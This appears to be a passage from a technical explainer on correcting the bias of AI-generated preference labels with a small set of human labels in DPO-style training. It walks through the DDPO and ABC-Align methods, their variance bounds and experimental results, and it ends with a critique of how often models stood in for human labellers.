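L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(model label) − (1/n) Σ wᵢ [ℓᵢ(model label) − ℓᵢ(human label)].

Suppose all the weights are 1, and the loss with the model's labels is 0.60 on the large set and 0.62 on the small set. With human labels, the loss on the small set is 0.70. The corrected loss is 0.60 − (0.62 − 0.70) = 0.68. On average, the two terms with model labels cancel, leaving the loss that human labels would have given on the large set.

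Let z be β times the amount by which the policy's log-ratio for the answer the person preferred exceeds its log-ratio for the other answer. The loss is −ln σ(z) with the human label and −ln σ(−z) with the opposite label, and the second is larger by z. So a pair contributes nothing to the correction when the two labels agree, and z when they differ. Each disagreement pulls the policy towards the human choice with the same force, however large the margin already is. A policy that memorises those pairs can therefore lower the loss without limit, as with the correction for a known flip rate described earlier.

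Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward the policy loses compared with the best one. Apart from constants, it is

√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · (error in the weights),

where v measures how flexible the policy is and ν is the share of pairs on which model and human labels differ. The first term shrinks as simulated labels accumulate. The second depends on the human sample, and it halves if disagreement falls from 40 to 10 per cent. The third disappears if the researcher knows the weights exactly.

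The proof assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy can represent the best solution. Both sets of prompts must also come from the same distribution, since the weights correct only for differences in the answers. The most demanding assumption is that the weights stay within bounds. A weight is the probability of both answers under the model that generated the large set, divided by their probability under the model that generated the human-labelled set. If each token of a 200-token answer is just 5 per cent more likely under the first model than under the second, the ratio for that answer is about 17,000. A few pairs would dominate the correction. It is safest to have people label a random part of the same dataset, which makes every weight 1.

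In the main experiments, the researchers took datasets with trusted labels, reversed 40 per cent of the labels at random to imitate an AI annotator, and then restored the trusted labels on a fifth of the pairs. In a further test, Qwen3 1.7B played the AI annotator and the much larger Qwen3 30B supplied the trusted labels. The table gives win rates, using a low sampling temperature where more than one was available.

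| Task | Errors in the AI labels | DPO on mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 40% reversed at random | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 40% reversed at random | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 40% reversed at random | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue | A smaller model's own errors | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO closed between 77 and 92 per cent of the gap between mixed and trusted labels when the errors were random reversals, and about 60 per cent with a real annotator. The annotator result is more relevant because the method is meant to remove bias, and random reversals don't favour any type of answer.

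These tests omit an important comparison with ordinary DPO trained on only the trusted fifth of the data. At the start of training, the policy assigns both answers in a pair the same probability of winning. In suitable units, the gradient for a human-labelled pair then has size ½, with an average square of ¼. The correction's gradient has size 1 where the model and human labels disagree and 0 elsewhere, so its average square is the disagreement rate. The correction is therefore noisier than training on the human labels alone when the disagreement rate exceeds about a quarter. In these experiments it was 38 to 40 per cent. The simulated labels may have contributed little, and a fifth of a large dataset may have been enough.

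Xia and colleagues also present a version based on IPO (DIPO), which doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. Its bound multiplies the error in the AI annotator by the error in the weights, so one can be poor if the other is good. However, DIPO labels new answers throughout training, and the researchers had to use language models for the trusted labels. When two models of different quality labelled summaries, DIPO raised the win rate from 77.6 to 79.0 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent with trusted labels throughout.

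### How far simulated labels can stretch a human sample

Giving the correction a smaller weight solves the problem of added noise, since a weight of zero leaves just the human labels. But there is a limit to what any weight can achieve. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that for corrections of this kind, as long as they are unbiased, the variance of the gradient can't fall below

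(1 − ρ²) σ² / n,

where σ² is the variance of the gradient for a single human-labelled pair and ρ is the correlation between the gradients that the human and model labels give on the same pair. The number of simulated labels doesn't appear in this formula. An unlimited supply of them is worth at most as much as multiplying the human sample by 1/(1 − ρ²).

At the start of training, ρ is roughly 2A − 1, where A is the share of pairs where the two labels agree.

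| Agreement with human labels | ρ | Largest gain, in human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 4% |
| 65% | 0.3 | 10% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 178% |

AlpacaFarm's pool of simulated annotators matched the human majority 65 per cent of the time, so an unbiased correction would have made 1,000 human labels worth about 1,100 at best. Better simulated annotators don't help much either when people are inconsistent. By the earlier estimate, crowdworkers pick the crowd's favourite 73 per cent of the time. A simulated annotator that always picked that favourite would therefore match a single human label 73 per cent of the time, which would make 1,000 human labels worth about 1,270.

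Frankel and colleagues get below this limit by accepting some bias. Their gradient is

(1 − a − b) g₁ + a g₂ + b g₃,

where g₁ uses the model's labels on the human-labelled pairs, g₂ uses the human labels on those same pairs, and g₃ uses the model's labels on the large set. With a = 1 the gradient is unbiased. With a = 0 and b = 1 it ignores people completely. In between, its bias is (1 − a)B, where B is the bias of the model's labels. When the large set is very large, the error is smallest at

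a = B² / (B² + S/n), with S = (1 − ρ²) σ²,

and the expected squared error is then a × S/n.

For example, suppose S is 0.36 and there are 100 human labels, so S/n is 0.0036. If the model's labels are nearly unbiased, with B² at 0.0009, the best a is 0.2 and the squared error is a fifth of the unbiased minimum. If B² is 0.09, the best a is 0.96 and accepting bias barely reduces the error. More human labels also move the best a towards 1, because they improve the unbiased estimate. B isn't known in advance, so for reward models and DPO the program adjusts a and b during training, using the gradients from each batch.

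This rule minimises the error of a single step. Over thousands of steps, random errors partly cancel, but a bias keeps pushing the policy in the same direction. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that some bias persists as long as *a* is below 1, and they offer a variant that removes it over time.

They tested the method on a reward model with trusted labels for 5 per cent of the training pairs. Four annotators of decreasing quality labelled the rest. In the table, "Unbiased" refers to PP-SSL, an earlier correction with an adjustable weight. The last four columns give accuracy on held-out pairs.

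| Annotator | Agreement | Trusted labels only | Mixed | Unbiased | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Random output layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align scores highest in every row. Mixing the labels helps when the annotator is good and hurts when it is poor, as expected. In the last row, the annotator agrees with the trusted labels half of the time, so it provides no information about them. In theory, ABC-Align should then reduce to the unbiased correction, which scored 66 per cent, but ABC-Align scored 71. With 2,000 held-out pairs, a five-point difference is unlikely to be sampling error. Some of ABC-Align's advantage must come from something other than the annotator's knowledge, perhaps smoother training, and the same may be true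 in the other rows.

### Who stood in for people

Most of these experiments used models or existing datasets where the argument calls for people.

| Experiment | Labels treated as human | Judge of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm's human pipeline | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers |
| AlpacaFarm's transfer test | Crowdworkers, for the comparison models | Crowdworkers |
| RLTHF | Preference labels supplied with the datasets | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
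| DDPO, summaries and dialogue | Preference labels supplied with the datasets | GPT-4o mini |
| DDPO, film reviews | GPT-4o mini | A sentiment classifier |
| DDPO, smaller annotator | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 30B |
| ABC-Align with DPO | UltraFeedback's labels | Held-out UltraFeedback labels |

The last row is the most misleading, partly because its "human" labels derive from GPT-4's ratings. Frankel and colleagues report that with 5 per cent human labels, ABC-Align ranked 72 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, against 64 per cent for training on the human labels alone. The rankings come from a DPO model's implicit reward, and accuracy measured this way predicted win rates poorly in earlier experiments.

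The corrections can still be right with human feedback. They need only labels that the researcher trusts, and the algebra is the same whether those labels come from a person or a larger model. However, crowdworkers are less consistent than a large model, so their labels are noisier, and the limit on unbiased corrections is tightest when the trusted labels are noisy.

A direct test could reuse AlpacaFarm's set-up. A researcher would buy 500 human labels and 10,000 simulated ones without added flips. They would train one model on the human labels, one on the simulated labels, and a third on both with a correction. Crowdworkers would then judge all three models. At AlpacaFarm's prices, the labels would cost $270 and the judgements $726.
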